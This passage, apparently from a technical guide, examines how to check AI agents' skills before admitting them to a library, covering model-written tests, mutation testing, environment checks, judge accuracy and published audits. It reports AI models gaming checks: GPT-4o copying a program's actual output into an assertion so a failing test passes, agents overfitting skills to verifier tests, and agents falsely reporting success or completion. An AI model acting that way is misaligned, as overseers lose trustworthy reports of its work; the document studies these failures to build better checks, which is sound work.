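Both tests run the same code on the same input. The one that expects 300 can only show whether the function's behavior changes later, which is useful for software that already works but doesn't help decide whether a new skill is correct. The model can make this mistake without running the function, by following the slice in its reasoning, arriving at 300, and writing that down as the expected value.

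The test that expects 600 works because the description says "including both". If the description said only "between January and March", the model would have to guess, and it might make the same wrong guess in the skill and in the test.

### Tests written from buggy code

Huang and colleagues also measured how seeing the code affects the tests a model writes. When the model had the description and a correct solution, 74% of its tests were right, compared with 47% when the solution was incorrect. Incorrect code without a description also gave 47%, so adding the description to incorrect code didn't help on average. The description alone gave 72%. An admission check runs before anyone knows whether the code is correct, so it makes sense to have the model write tests from the description alone.

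The effect also appeared in 41 tasks from real software projects, where tests written from correct code found 13.5% of the bugs and tests written from the buggy code found 7.1%. These tasks were unusually favorable, because the researchers kept only those of the original 993 for which the models could write some correct tests.

One of their findings seems encouraging for self-testing. On average, incorrect code from elsewhere lowered test accuracy by 17.1 points compared with correct code, while a model's own incorrect code lowered it by only 8.5. But results varied widely. On HumanEval, GPT-4's own incorrect code lowered its test accuracy by 16.1 points, while incorrect code from elsewhere did not lower it. The comparison also includes only tasks that the model has solved both correctly and incorrectly, so it leaves out the tasks that a model misreads every time, where its tests are most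 likely to repeat its mistake.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, use a more exact measure. A test can pass on buggy code because it never triggers the bug, so they call a test *misguided* only if it passes on the buggy version and fails on the fixed one, and *effective* if it does the opposite. About 94% of the tests that passed on the buggy code also passed on the fixed code, so they were not misguided by this definition.

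They used 318 Java methods with real bugs, from a collection called Defects4J, and eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. The percentages are shares of all the tests that the models wrote:

| What the model saw when writing tests | Misguided | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Buggy code, with an instruction to look for bugs first | 3.85% | 3.06% |
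| Buggy code and a description | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| Neither code nor description | 1.62% | 2.52% |
| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Description only, written after looking for bugs | 1.91% | 4.98% |

When models could see the buggy code, they wrote more tests that treated the bug as correct behavior than tests that exposed it. Asking them to look for bugs first didn't help, and neither did adding a description while the code was still visible. Hiding the code without replacing it reduced the tests that accepted the bug the most, but the models then had to guess what the method was for, and over 40% of their tests failed on both the buggy and the fixed code.

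The best results came from replacing the code with a description of what it should do, which the same model wrote after looking for bugs. The number of methods with at least one effective test rose from 45 to 87, but almost three quarters of the bugs still had no valid test that exposed them. This approach requires one extra call to the model. It also produced slightly more tests that failed on both versions, 18% compared with 16%, and in an admission check such tests would reject correct skills.

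Some of the descriptions included bugs because a model had written them from buggy code. Of the 318 that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote, 15% preserved the bug and 62% described the correct behavior. A skill library can often avoid this problem by basing its tests on the original task, which existed before the code. Many libraries, such as VOYAGER's, also store a description that a model wrote after the skill was finished, but tests should not be based on it because it could contain the skill's bug.

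A model that is better at programming may be no less likely to be misled by buggy code when it writes tests. Zhao and colleagues found that models that wrote a higher share of effective tests when shown fixed code also tended to write a higher share of misguided ones when shown buggy code (a correlation of 0.72). Huang and colleagues had found no clear link between coding ability and being misled.

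### Repairing the test instead of the skill

When a skill fails a test, either the skill or the test could be wrong. If the model can change both, the easiest way to get a pass is to change the expected value in the test.

*CITYWALK* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that writes tests for C++ programs. It describes a case in which one of GPT-4o's tests failed and the error message revealed the program's actual output. GPT-4o then used that value in its assertion, so the test passed without establishing that the program was right. The paper doesn't report how often this happens, but the system is designed to avoid it by sending the model error messages from tests that don't compile and withholding those from tests whose assertions fail.

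An experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that models write more misguided tests when they can see the buggy code. When a test failed to run, the researchers returned the error message to the model and asked for a revision. After three rounds, the average model had gained 32 misguided tests and 18 effective ones if it saw the buggy code, compared with 18 misguided and 36 effective if it saw a description instead.

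*Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 178 publications, cites evidence that filtering out tests that fail on the current code can remove tests that expose its defects. Some test-writing tools do this because they assume that the code already works. Anyone who builds an admission check on such a tool needs to turn that step off.

A sensible rule is to keep the tests fixed while the model repairs the skill, as CoEvoSkills does, and to change an expected value only if the task description justifies it. The skill's output is never a sufficient reason. (Agents that tamper with tests deliberately are a further problem.)

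### Finding a better expected value

Writing the tests before the code is the easiest remedy, since it only changes the order of the work. The model then has no code or output to copy from. The builder can also run the tests on an empty function first, and any test that passes is too weak. However, a model that has misread the task can still put the misreading into the tests and then write code to match. Early tests may also miss details that the agent discovers only while doing the task, such as a second header line in the sales file.

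Writing the tests in a separate session takes at least one more model call and keeps the session that wrote the code from passing on its reasoning. It doesn't remove mistakes that the model makes in every session. Having a model from another family write the tests should help somewhat, for the same reasons as with critics.

An expected value from outside the model is better than either. It can come from a solved example, as in LATM, or from a total that somebody in the office has already checked. It can also come from official documentation, and OpenSkill, a successor to CoEvoSkills, looks for such material itself. An older program that does the same job can also provide a reference. JSONATG, a system that Chu and colleagues describe, runs the same tests on two versions of a software library and treats any failure that appears only in the newer version as a possible bug. Developers confirmed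 47 of the 59 resulting bug reports. However, somebody has to find a suitable reference and investigate the disagreements.

If there is no reference, a system can have models write several versions of the program and compare them. ConVerTest, another system in the survey, builds on CodeT's idea this way. It finds the group of programs that agree most and uses one of them to filter the tests, which raised the share of valid tests by 7 to 39 percentage points. Agreement helps most against careless, one-off errors. It doesn't catch an error the model makes consistently, such as leaving out the last month, because the programs in the largest group will share that error.

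It is sometimes possible to do without an exact value and assert a *property*, a relation that must hold for every input. For the sales function, January to March plus April should equal January to April:

```python
s = [100, 200, 300, 400]
assert (sales_between(s, 1, 3) + sales_between(s, 4, 4)
        == sales_between(s, 1, 4))
```

The faulty function returns 300 and 0 on the left and 600 on the right, so the test fails without anyone having to know the correct total. The same property applies to any list of sales, so a program can check it on thousands of random lists. The difficulty is finding properties that exclude enough wrong answers. A function that always returned zero would pass this test, so it helps to add at least one exact value from a reliable source.

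### Breaking the skill on purpose

*Mutation testing* measures how well a set of tests detects errors. A tool makes many copies of the program with one small error in each, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of these copies, called mutants, that make at least one test fail. Zhang and colleagues used mutation testing on CITYWALK's tests for two C++ projects. The tests caught 5,088 of 6,272 mutants in one and 754 of 844 in the other.

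Running the tests on mutants, which are deliberately broken copies of the skill, can reveal tests that pass even when the code is wrong. Suppose a skill adds up sales over a range of months, and its test uses the sales `[100, 200, 0]` and expects 300 for months 1 to 3. A mutant that leaves out the last month also returns 300, so the test misses the error. Changing the last month's sales to a nonzero number fixes the test.

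The model can also use surviving mutants as specific targets for new tests. MuTAP, a system described in Chu and colleagues' survey, shows the model these mutants and prompts it to write tests that catch them. Its tests detected 1,623 of 1,710 faulty programs written by students, while tests from Pynguin, a conventional test generator, detected 1,155. This is stronger evidence than a mutation score because people made the errors.

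But mutation testing doesn't check whether the expected values are correct. If a mutation happens to correct the slice in the faulty sales function, the function returns 600, the test that expects 300 fails, and the tool counts the correction as an error that the test caught. Chu and colleagues report that mutation scores and coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, are unreliable when the tests come from buggy code and are supposed to expose its bugs. They also cite a checksum program whose tests ran every statement but contained no correct assertion. A builder should settle where the expected values come from before computing either measure.

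### Tests for written instructions

An instruction package has no function to call, so ordinary code coverage can't show which parts of it a test used. *Skill Coverage* (2026) adapts code coverage by turning each instruction into a condition and the behavior that should follow, such as "if the file has a header row, skip it." It then checks the records of test runs to see whether the condition came up and whether the agent followed the instruction.

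This separates untested instructions from those the agent ignored. An untested instruction needs another test task. For the ignored ones, the researchers emphasized the original wording and ran the same tasks again. A perfect score would still not show that the package is correct, because the instructions themselves could be wrong, for example by telling the agent to add up the wrong column.

Mutation testing also has a counterpart for skills. The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for developing an agent's main instructions that derives tests of the agent's behavior, then checks those tests with deliberately altered behavior. For a skill package, a builder could delete or reverse one instruction and see whether any test fails. If none does, either the tests are too weak or the model would have behaved the same way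 without the instruction. Because an agent's results vary from run to run, each altered package needs several complete runs, so this is practical only for the few instructions where a mistake would be serious.

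## Checking the result in the environment

Many skills are useful for what they change rather than what they return. A skill that marks an invoice as paid may return nothing, so a test of its output has nothing to compare. An environment check runs the skill and then inspects what changed, such as a file, a database row, a web page, an inventory count, or the position of a cup on a table.

For the office agent, a check on a skill called `mark_paid` could look like this:

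```python
before = read_invoices()     # {1041: "unpaid", 1042: "unpaid", ...}
mark_paid(1042)
after = read_invoices()
assert after[1042] == "paid"
```

The last line reads the company's own records, so the result doesn't depend on whether the agent reports success. But a model writing that line can misread the task as easily as it can when writing any other test.

### State checks and judges

The invoice check is deterministic: the same records always produce the same verdict. Papers call this a "verifier" or "verification by execution", but they also use those terms for a different design, in which the system runs the skill and a language model then judges from screenshots or a log whether it worked. This second design is a critic with better evidence, and it makes the same kinds of mistakes as other critics. VOYAGER's critic falls in between, since the game supplies an exact inventory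 and GPT-4 interprets it. Readers can tell the designs apart by checking what produces the final yes or no.

Deterministic checks can also be wrong. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots and other physical systems, describes an audit that found 22 bugs in seven robot-simulation benchmarks. One success check counted a bottle knocked off the table as a bottle placed in a bin. After the auditors' fixes, one method's score on a set of tasks rose from 0.4% to 53.2%, moving it from last place to first. In a separate analysis of 413 failed runs by one strong agent, 98 failed because of success conditions that the instruction left out or contradicted. But once somebody finds the faulty line in a deterministic check, they can correct it and rerun the check on every earlier result.

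### SkillCraft's rule against empty results

Chen, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCraft*, built a benchmark of 126 tasks that repeat the same steps for several items, such as collecting profiles of dog breeds from a public web service. The agent can save a sequence of tool calls as a function and reuse it for the next item. What the paper calls a Coding Verifier checks each function in three stages:

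1. When the agent submits a skill, a parser rejects code with syntax errors and returns the line number.
2. If the skill fails when it runs, the system returns the error message and the inputs so that the agent can repair it.
3. If the skill runs, the system inspects the output and rejects the skill when more than half of the fields are "Unknown", None or 0.

Only the rule about empty fields checks the skill's output. It targets a common failure in which a function requests a field from a web service under the wrong name and gets back nothing, with no error. The rule needs no expected value, so it works for any skill, but it makes predictable mistakes. It would pass `total_sales` because it returns a believable number, and it would fail a correct daily report for a shop that was closed most of the month.

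Partly empty results also pass. In the paper's example, a skill that fetches a breed's profile may leave the temperament blank for a rare breed, and one blank among several fields is well under half, so the result passes. Another skill then crashes when it tries to split the temperament into words, and so does the higher-level skill that was compiling an encyclopedia. When Chen and colleagues let skills call other skills, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 90% to 79%, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet's stayed at 96%. Yet often 95 to 99% of skill calls in this mode ran successfully, so a high execution rate is weak evidence that tasks succeed.

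A builder can improve on the 50% rule by having each skill declare which fields it must fill and which may be zero. The declaration takes a few lines per skill and would have caught the missing temperament, as long as a test run included a rare breed.

### Agent Skill Induction's second run

*Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent Skill Induction (ASI), a method for agents that operate websites. ASI makes the agent redo the original task with the new skill. The system uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet for every role.

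In the paper's example, a shop manager wants to know how many reviews contain the word "satisfied". The agent opens the marketing menu, opens the reviews, searches for the word and replies "2". If a judge model approves this first attempt, the system writes two functions, `open_marketing_reviews` and `search_reviews`, and rewrites the recorded steps to call them.

Next, the system deletes every step after the last call to a new skill. Otherwise, the recorded reply "2" would go to the manager even if the skills worked badly. The system then runs the shortened sequence on the website, and the agent has to finish the task from wherever the skills left it. The library receives the new skills that the run called, provided that the run called at least one, every skill call changed the page, and the judge approves the result.

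Deleting the remaining steps protects against lucky passes with little effort, and other systems could easily copy it. The page-change condition is much weaker because clicking the wrong link also changes the page. The condition would also reject a skill that only reads something. The decision therefore depends mostly on the judge, which is told to be strict and is given the request, the actions, the final page and the agent's reply. The paper credits its results mainly to a "programmatic verification guarantee", but the program only produces the run that a model then judges.

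WebArena, the benchmark of 812 web tasks used to test ASI, has a program that scores each task. The researchers used it only for the final results because an agent on an unfamiliar website would have no such program, so the evidence for the check is its effect on later tasks. ASI's skills passed the check in 15.6% of turns, while an older system that stored written instructions without running them added skills in 31.4%. On the shopping site, agents succeeded on 32.6% of tasks with unchecked written skills and 39.0% with checked skills converted to text. The older system scored 34.8% on the same site in the main results table, so the gain is about 4 to 6 points. Some of it may come from writing skills as programs first rather than from the check, since the unchecked skills often contained redundant steps and details from a single example.

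### How accurate judges of computer use are

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared three judges on runs by Fara-7B, a small model that operates a web browser. In-house experts labeled 140 runs as successes or failures. Outside annotators labeled another 106, with at least two people on each run.

WebVoyager's judge looks at the screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge selects the most relevant screenshots and also reads the full list of actions. The researchers' own Universal Verifier writes a list of criteria for the task, then looks for the most relevant screenshots for each one.

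The error rates in the table are for runs, not skills. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement with people after correcting for chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judge and model | False accepts, 140 runs | False rejects | κ | False accepts, 106 runs | False rejects | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
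| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

The 1% is probably too optimistic, because the researchers developed the Universal Verifier over 32 experiments scored on those same 140 runs. The 8% is a better guide, but even that rate can let through too many failures when an agent fails often. The published figures imply that only about one in six of the 106 runs succeeded, and that more than a third of the runs the Universal Verifier passed were failures.

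The Universal Verifier's κ of 0.58 is about as high as could be expected with these labels, since the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.53 to 0.57. The annotators also overlooked some failures. After reading the verifier's reasons, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure.

The researchers conclude that the improvement came from the design, because giving the older judges GPT-5.2 raised κ only modestly (and lowered it for WebJudge on the 140 runs). But κ understates the newer model's benefit for an admission check. Switching to GPT-5.2 cut the WebVoyager judge's false accepts from 45% to 10% on the 140 runs, and although more false rejects mostly offset this drop, they are less harmful.

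Roughly half of the gain from the Universal Verifier's design reportedly comes from better criteria. Models tend to invent requirements that aren't in the task, and a model that writes and applies the criteria in a single call fits them to whatever the agent did. The Universal Verifier therefore writes its criteria from the task alone, before it sees the run. It also scores the run once without the screenshots and once with them, which exposes claims by the agent that the screenshots don't support.

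Judges and people sometimes disagree because they define success differently. No judge tested on AgentRewardBench, an earlier collection of 1,302 labeled runs, had a pass precision above 70%. But when Rosset and colleagues applied their own rules to 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's experts had labeled successful, they counted 8 as failures. Their rules allow an agent to book the right table through a different website, but not to add a warranty nobody asked for. A builder has to decide how to label such cases before measuring a judge, or the judge's error rate will partly reflect the labels.

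*AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports much better figures for a judge similar to WebJudge, which checks tasks on a simulated desktop. People agreed with its verdict in 88 of 100 randomly chosen cases. In a separate test, the researchers altered the results of runs that people had confirmed as successful. The judge still accepted 12% of the runs in which the change subtly broke the task, for example by saving a file under almost the right name or in a similar-looking folder. It accepted 94% of those with a harmless change, such as a resized window.

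The results table gives no counts for the altered cases, so the precision of the 12% is unclear. The errors were also planted, which may make the judge look better than it is, as it did with the code critics. A builder doesn't need a judge to catch a wrong filename, because one line of code can test whether the file exists at the right path.

### What the final state leaves out

Suppose a robot has to move a cup to a tray 60 centimeters away, and a tall glass stands halfway between them. A model writes this skill and this check:

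```python
def put_cup_on_tray():
    grasp(find("cup"))
    move_to(above(find("tray")))
    release()

def succeeded():
    return distance(position("cup"), position("tray")) < 0.05   # meters
```

The arm carries the cup in a straight line, 10 centimeters above the table. The glass is 15 centimeters tall, so the arm knocks it over. The cup still lands on the tray, `succeeded()` returns `True`, and the skill enters the library as a way to put a cup on a tray.

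Comparing the position of the glass before and after the run would catch this collision, but not one in which the glass wobbled and settled back in place. Detecting that would require a record of contacts during the movement. If the table had been empty, neither check would have found anything, though the code would have been just as dangerous.

The check can also pass by luck. If an earlier run left the cup on the tray, `succeeded()` returns `True` even if the gripper misses the cup. It also returns `True` if the cup is lying on its side or about to roll off.

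Collisions on the way to a correct result are common. Li and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents with skills were told to avoid obstacles but still displaced them in most episodes. On another benchmark, 38 to 56% of successful runs in simulated kitchens broke at least one safety rule. In those runs, neural networks controlled the robot directly rather than through generated code, but a final-state check would miss violations along the way in both cases.

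Software skills have the same problem. `mark_paid` could pass its check even if it marked every invoice as paid. A skill that replaces a folder by deleting it and restoring a backup ends in the right state, but a crash between the two steps would lose the files. If an agent's first attempt put an item in a shopping cart, a second attempt on the same account can seem to succeed without doing anything.

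A judge working from a list of criteria can miss side effects too, since no list covers everything an agent might do. The Universal Verifier makes a separate pass over the run to look for actions nobody requested. It also scores how well the agent carried out the steps separately from whether the user got what they wanted, which helps identify runs that succeeded despite bad steps.

### How robot skill libraries admit code

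Most of the robot libraries described here admit skills in simulation, where software can read the exact position of every object and reset the scene easily. *Lifelong Robot Library Learning* (Tziafas and Kasaei, 2024) describes an early example for robot arms that rearrange objects on a table. GPT-3.5 writes the code for a task, and a separate call writes code that checks for success using contacts and positions from the simulator. These measurements are reliable, but the test that uses them is still written by a model.

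The system stores successful attempts in a memory. The model later merges similar ones into general functions, adds these to the library, and replays the tasks. If a task that used to work now fails, the system puts its working example back into the memory, updated to use the new functions. It doesn't remove any function from the library, so the success code filters the examples more strictly than the skills made from them.

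The researchers then ran the agent on two real arms without further adaptation. Most errors came from collisions and misidentified objects, both of which a check on final positions in simulation can easily miss.

Later systems usually require more than one success. In ASPIRE, which Li and colleagues describe in their survey, a fresh agent must reproduce a repair on the original task before other agents can use it. Skill2Real accepts an update only if 25 runs from starting states not used in training support it. Without this step, success on a simulated benchmark fell from 56.3% to 43.0%. RoboBridge replaces a skill only if the new version does better on separate starting states. Without this check, its success rate fell from 94% to 63% on one set of tasks and from 83% to 69% on another. These experiments measure the finished system's performance, not the number of flawed skills in the library,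 but they are some of the most direct evidence that an admission check is worthwhile.

A skill that passes in simulation can still fail on hardware. ReSkill rebuilds each real task in simulation from a human demonstration, and its programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. In a study of robotic endoscopy, a controller that had looked sound when replayed on recorded data failed all 16 physical attempts.

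*OpenGo* (2026) describes a robot dog whose new skills go through code review and simulation tests, then enter the library, and then run on the real machine. This order protects the hardware, but the first physical trial comes after admission. A builder could admit the skill provisionally until it has worked on the robot. The trial also has to be on the robot that will use the skill. The system in *Efficient Skill Grounding via Code Refactoring with Small Language Models* (2026) validates each skill on one reference arm, and a small model rewrites the parts that depend on the body before another robot uses the skill.

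*RESET* (2026) derives a real task's success condition from a single human demonstration and builds a simulated copy of the scene. It replays the demonstration in the copy to test whether the copy is accurate. The success condition is read-only, so the agent can't loosen it while improving the skill. The resulting programs succeeded in 80% of 280 trials on four real robots.

On hardware, exact positions are often unavailable, so a model has to judge success from camera images. The best of 13 such judges on FailBench, a benchmark of robot manipulation attempts, averaged 77% accuracy, with successes and failures weighted equally. A judge built by the agent itself can be much less reliable. In one simulated experiment, an agent tuned a success detector on sixteen episodes. The detector then reported success 699 times, and 91% of those reports were wrong. The agent stored them as facts and finished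 with a score of 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% in two other runs with the same setup.

A better view can help agents judge whether they have completed a task. When agents controlling simulated drones could write a small program to move the camera or probe the object before deciding, false reports of completion fell from 25 to 5 in 60 trials.

### Designing the runs

The simplest improvement to a one-run check is to reset the environment and run the skill again. A skill that works half the time passes a single run 50% of the time, but passes five in a row only 3% of the time. But a skill that works 90% of the time would also fail this five-run check in 41% of cases. Even after 20 independent runs without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence).

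Too few runs can make a check useless. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent revised the software around another agent and kept only revisions that did better on the same cases. Success on separate tasks rose from 51% to 67% with 100 runs per round, but fell to 47% with five.

A reset has to restore everything the skill can change, including accounts and caches, and remove files left by earlier attempts. If that is impossible, as it may be on a live website, a test account or a local copy is the best substitute. The builder should also run the success check once before the skill starts, because if the check already passes, passing it again after the run doesn't show that the skill worked.

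Repeating a test from the same starting state mainly reveals random failures. Finding hidden assumptions requires changing the starting state, such as by varying the number of invoices, starting with an item already in the cart, or placing a glass in the robot's path. One robot program succeeded in 94.4% of runs from new starting states but in only 9% after somebody moved the camera, because its code assumed a fixed camera position without checking it. Changing only the object positions would not have revealed this assumption.

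To catch side effects, the check can compare the whole relevant state with what it should be. For the invoices, this takes one line:

```python
assert after == {**before, 1042: "paid"}
```

The expression on the right copies the old records and changes only invoice 1042, so the test fails if the skill altered any other invoice. In a larger system, the builder has to choose what to compare, because timestamps and log files change on every run. Money, permissions, sent messages and deleted files are good places to start.

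Finally, the system should log how the skill reached the result as well as the result itself: each command with its arguments, each page or file it touched, and, for a robot, contacts, forces and speeds. Fixed rules can then reject a run that deleted a file outside its folder or pressed too hard on an object, even if the final state is correct. These rules are most useful if they also run while the skill is operating, because a check made afterward can keep the skill out of the library but can't prevent damage such as a broken glass.

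## Measuring how often flawed skills pass

Papers on skill libraries usually report how well an agent performs with the finished library. That result depends on the model, the retrieval and the skills as well as the check, so it can't show how many flawed skills the check lets in. Measuring the check itself takes a separate audit, which extends the screening procedure for critics to any kind of check:

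1. Collect candidate skills from the agent that will use the library, including those it would normally throw away.
2. Run the check on every candidate, and record the verdict, the version of the skill and the number of the attempt.
3. Grade every candidate with ground-truth tests that neither the agent nor the check has seen.
4. Count the correct accepts, false accepts, false rejects and correct rejects.

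Measuring the false-accept rate requires grading rejected candidates as well as the skills admitted to the library. Grading only the admitted skills gives pass precision, but not the number of flawed candidates the check rejected.

The ground-truth tests should cover everything in the skill's description. For `total_sales`, they would include a thirty-row file and a file with the amounts in another column. An instruction package also needs several runs per test.

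Trusted tests can also be wrong. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) screened the graders of 267 benchmark tasks before relying on them, and dropped 45 tasks because of confirmed faults. In 35 of these, the grader counted skipped tests as passes. The screening included running each grader twice on the same case and disabling its conditions one at a time to see whether any verdict changed. An audit of skills could use both methods.

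The precision of a measured false-accept rate depends on the number of flawed candidates, not the total. Even if none of 59 flawed candidates passes, the true rate could be as high as 5% (at 95% confidence).

### How OpenSkill builds its tests

The published audit closest to this design is in *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026). Their system starts with only a task description and its input files. It has no solved examples or record of earlier successes, so it must find its own material for both the skill and the tests.

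It searches the web twice. The first search collects background for writing the skill, such as documentation and code examples. The second looks for facts that could serve as expected results:

- values that a person could work out by hand for a small, well-known input
- known properties of a dataset, such as its number of rows
- ways to repeat the calculation with a different tool
- published programs with known inputs and outputs

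A filter removes the benchmark's name from every query so that the search doesn't turn up the answers.

One model session then writes one to four skills and uses them on the task. A second session, the verifier, writes up to 60 exact assertions about the output files. It receives the task, input files, output and facts from the second search, but not the first session's conversation or code. The two sessions share a working environment, so their separation depends on what each is told rather than on file permissions. The ground-truth tests are outside that environment.

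If an assertion fails, the first session gets a list of failures and revises the skills. A small model also classifies each failure as a likely bug or a likely gap in knowledge, and a gap triggers another search. The process stops when every assertion passes or after three rounds of repair, and the system keeps the latest version.

This design follows most of the advice on model-written tests. The verifier doesn't see the code, and at least some of its expected values come from outside the model. With Claude Opus 4.6, the resulting skills raised the average score on SkillsBench from 25.5% to 43.6%.

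### The audit of 84 tasks

Yan and colleagues compared the verifier's verdicts with the ground-truth results on 84 SkillsBench tasks. They published percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| | Passed the ground-truth tests | Failed them |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier passed it** | 33 | 25 |
| **Verifier failed it** | 8 | 18 |

The verifier passed 58 candidates, and 33 of them were correct, a pass precision of 57%. Admitting all 84 candidates unchecked would have given a library with 41 correct skills, or 49%, so the verifier raised the share of correct skills by only 8 percentage points. It passed 25 of the 43 flawed candidates, a false-accept rate of 58%. With so few flawed candidates, the true rate could plausibly be from 43% to 72%.

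The verdicts carry some information, since a relationship this strong would appear by chance only about 3.5% of the time if they were unrelated to correctness. But more than half of the flawed candidates passed, which makes it hard to accept Yan and colleagues' conclusion that the tests track the true outcomes "closely enough to gate skill generation on their own".

They sorted the 25 false accepts into three kinds:

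- In 12 tasks, the output was nearly right and passed an average of 81% of the ground-truth tests. It still counted as a failure because a task scores nothing unless every test passes.
- In 11 tasks, the output had the right form but was partly wrong, for example a valid data file with incorrect numbers. These passed an average of 52% of the tests.
- In 2 tasks, the output failed every ground-truth test. One involved searching for similar chemicals and the other translating code, and the verifier didn't know enough about either to write useful tests.

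Counting the 12 near-misses as correct would raise pass precision to 78%. But some of the 18 correctly rejected candidates may also have been near-misses, so the share of correct candidates would probably rise too, and the verifier's advantage over admitting everything might not grow much.

The strict standard is usually better for a skill library, because a skill that handles ordinary months but miscounts refunds would pass most tests and still cause errors in later tasks. But some near-misses, such as a wrong column heading, are harmless, so an audit should record which tests failed as well as how many.

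Five of the eight false rejects happened because the verifier's tests never ran properly, mostly on unusual tasks such as security patches and formal proofs. The other three passed 89 to 97% of the verifier's tests and failed one or two that were too strict. An audit should record a crashed test as "no verdict", because a crashed test needs a different repair from one that rejects good work.

The audit may overstate the verifier's accuracy for two reasons. First, according to the paper's appendix, a candidate was correct only if it passed every test in all five runs, but the average score would then have been 49%, not 43.6%. The figures fit better if one successful run was enough, so some of the 33 correct accepts were probably skills that worked only some of the time. Second, a small amount of ground-truth information leaked to the verifier, because the system revealed whether a skill had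 passed the ground-truth tests when it called the verifier again to write deeper tests.

The audit also graded each skill on whether it solved the task it came from, which is an easier standard than working on every task its description covers.

### Why broad coverage didn't give reliable verdicts

The same paper reports that the verifier's tests covered 88.9% of what the ground-truth tests were meant to check. Across 15 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 judged that 120 of the 135 ground-truth tests had the same purpose as at least one of the verifier's tests.

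Coverage can be that high alongside a 58% false-accept rate because it measures only whether tests have the same purpose. Two tests that both "check the total" count as a match even if they expect different totals, so the verifier's test can count toward coverage when its expected value is wrong or its tolerance is too loose.

All-or-nothing grading also makes small gaps matter. The 15 tasks had an average of nine ground-truth tests each. If every test had an independent 88.9% chance of a match, all nine would have a match in only about 35% of tasks. In practice the gaps cluster, since many of the unmatched tests checked for cheating or for qualities that take expert knowledge to judge. Still, failing a single unmatched test is enough to make most skills false accepts.

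Writing more tests didn't stop flawed skills from passing. The verifier wrote a median of 3.4 times as many test functions as the benchmark included, but most of the extra assertions checked formats, data types and boundary values. A builder who reports coverage should therefore also report the false-accept rate.

### What happened with more rounds of repair

More rounds of repair also didn't help. On SocialMaze, a benchmark of social reasoning, OpenSkill scored 82.7% with up to three rounds, 79.9% with up to five and 78.0% with up to ten. The same model scored 81.6% without any skill, so the skills produced under the five- and ten-round limits lowered its score.

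Yan and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, in which the agent keeps adjusting the skill to satisfy the verifier's tests and some of the adjustments make it worse at the real task. The differences are only a few points, on one benchmark with one model, so the best number of rounds may well differ elsewhere. But a builder can't assume that a skill that passed after ten repairs is safer than one that passed after two, and the later pass may be weaker evidence that the skill works.

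### Ten agents checking their own work

In a larger study, *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents check solutions to single tasks. They tested ten agents on 89 command-line tasks, three times each. These agents write files and run commands, and usually test their work before they stop.

The difficulty in such a study is that the final result doesn't show whether the agent's first check was right. An agent may find an error and fix it, or break something that worked. The researchers therefore reconstructed the moment of the check:

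1. Three judge models read the record of a run and identified the command after which a complete solution first existed.
2. The judges classified the agent's first round of checks after that point as exposing an error, finding none, or giving no usable result.
3. The researchers started a fresh environment, replayed the agent's commands up to that point, and ran the benchmark's official tests on the result.

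In one run, the agent had to complete a formal proof that addition gives the same result in either order. It wrote a full proof and compiled it, and the compiler reported an error. The replay confirmed that this first proof was wrong. The agent then corrected one step, and the new version compiled and passed the official tests.

The replay worked in 98% of cases. The judges' labels are less certain, because the three models scored 77% to 87% against human-checked labels from 20 runs.

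Agents checked their first complete solution in 99.5% of runs, but their checks exposed only 61.43% of the wrong solutions. The agents may have noticed even fewer, because a check counted as exposing an error if its output contradicted the task, whether or not the agent saw the problem. Correct solutions passed 90.25% of the time, but only 51.52% of the solutions that passed were correct.

Failed checks were much more informative. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. The agents repaired 49.36% of the errors they detected. Repair rates ranged from 24% to 76%, varying more than detection rates, and agents that repaired more errors also finished with much higher scores.

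The study graded solutions to tasks rather than stored skills, and its agents checked their own work in the same session, while some admission checks use a separate session. The replay method applies directly to skills, because a builder can save each candidate at the time of the check and grade it later. The error rates are reasonable starting values for an agent that tests its own code, but they are probably too low for a library, whose skills also have to work on other tasks.

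### How the same check can look good or bad

The results for individual agents show why pass precision needs a baseline:

| Agent | First solutions that were correct | Wrong solutions detected | Passes that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% |

Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, detected the largest share of its errors in this group, but its passes were the least reliable sign of a correct solution. It made so many errors that the undetected ones outnumbered its correct solutions. GPT-5.5 missed half of its errors, but it made far fewer.

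The formula for pass precision makes it possible to separate these effects. Suppose a check passes 90% of correct candidates and 39% of flawed ones, which is close to the average for the ten agents:

| Correct candidates out of 100 | Correct ones admitted | Flawed ones admitted | Pass precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27 | 27 | 50% |
| 50 | 45 | 20 | 70% |
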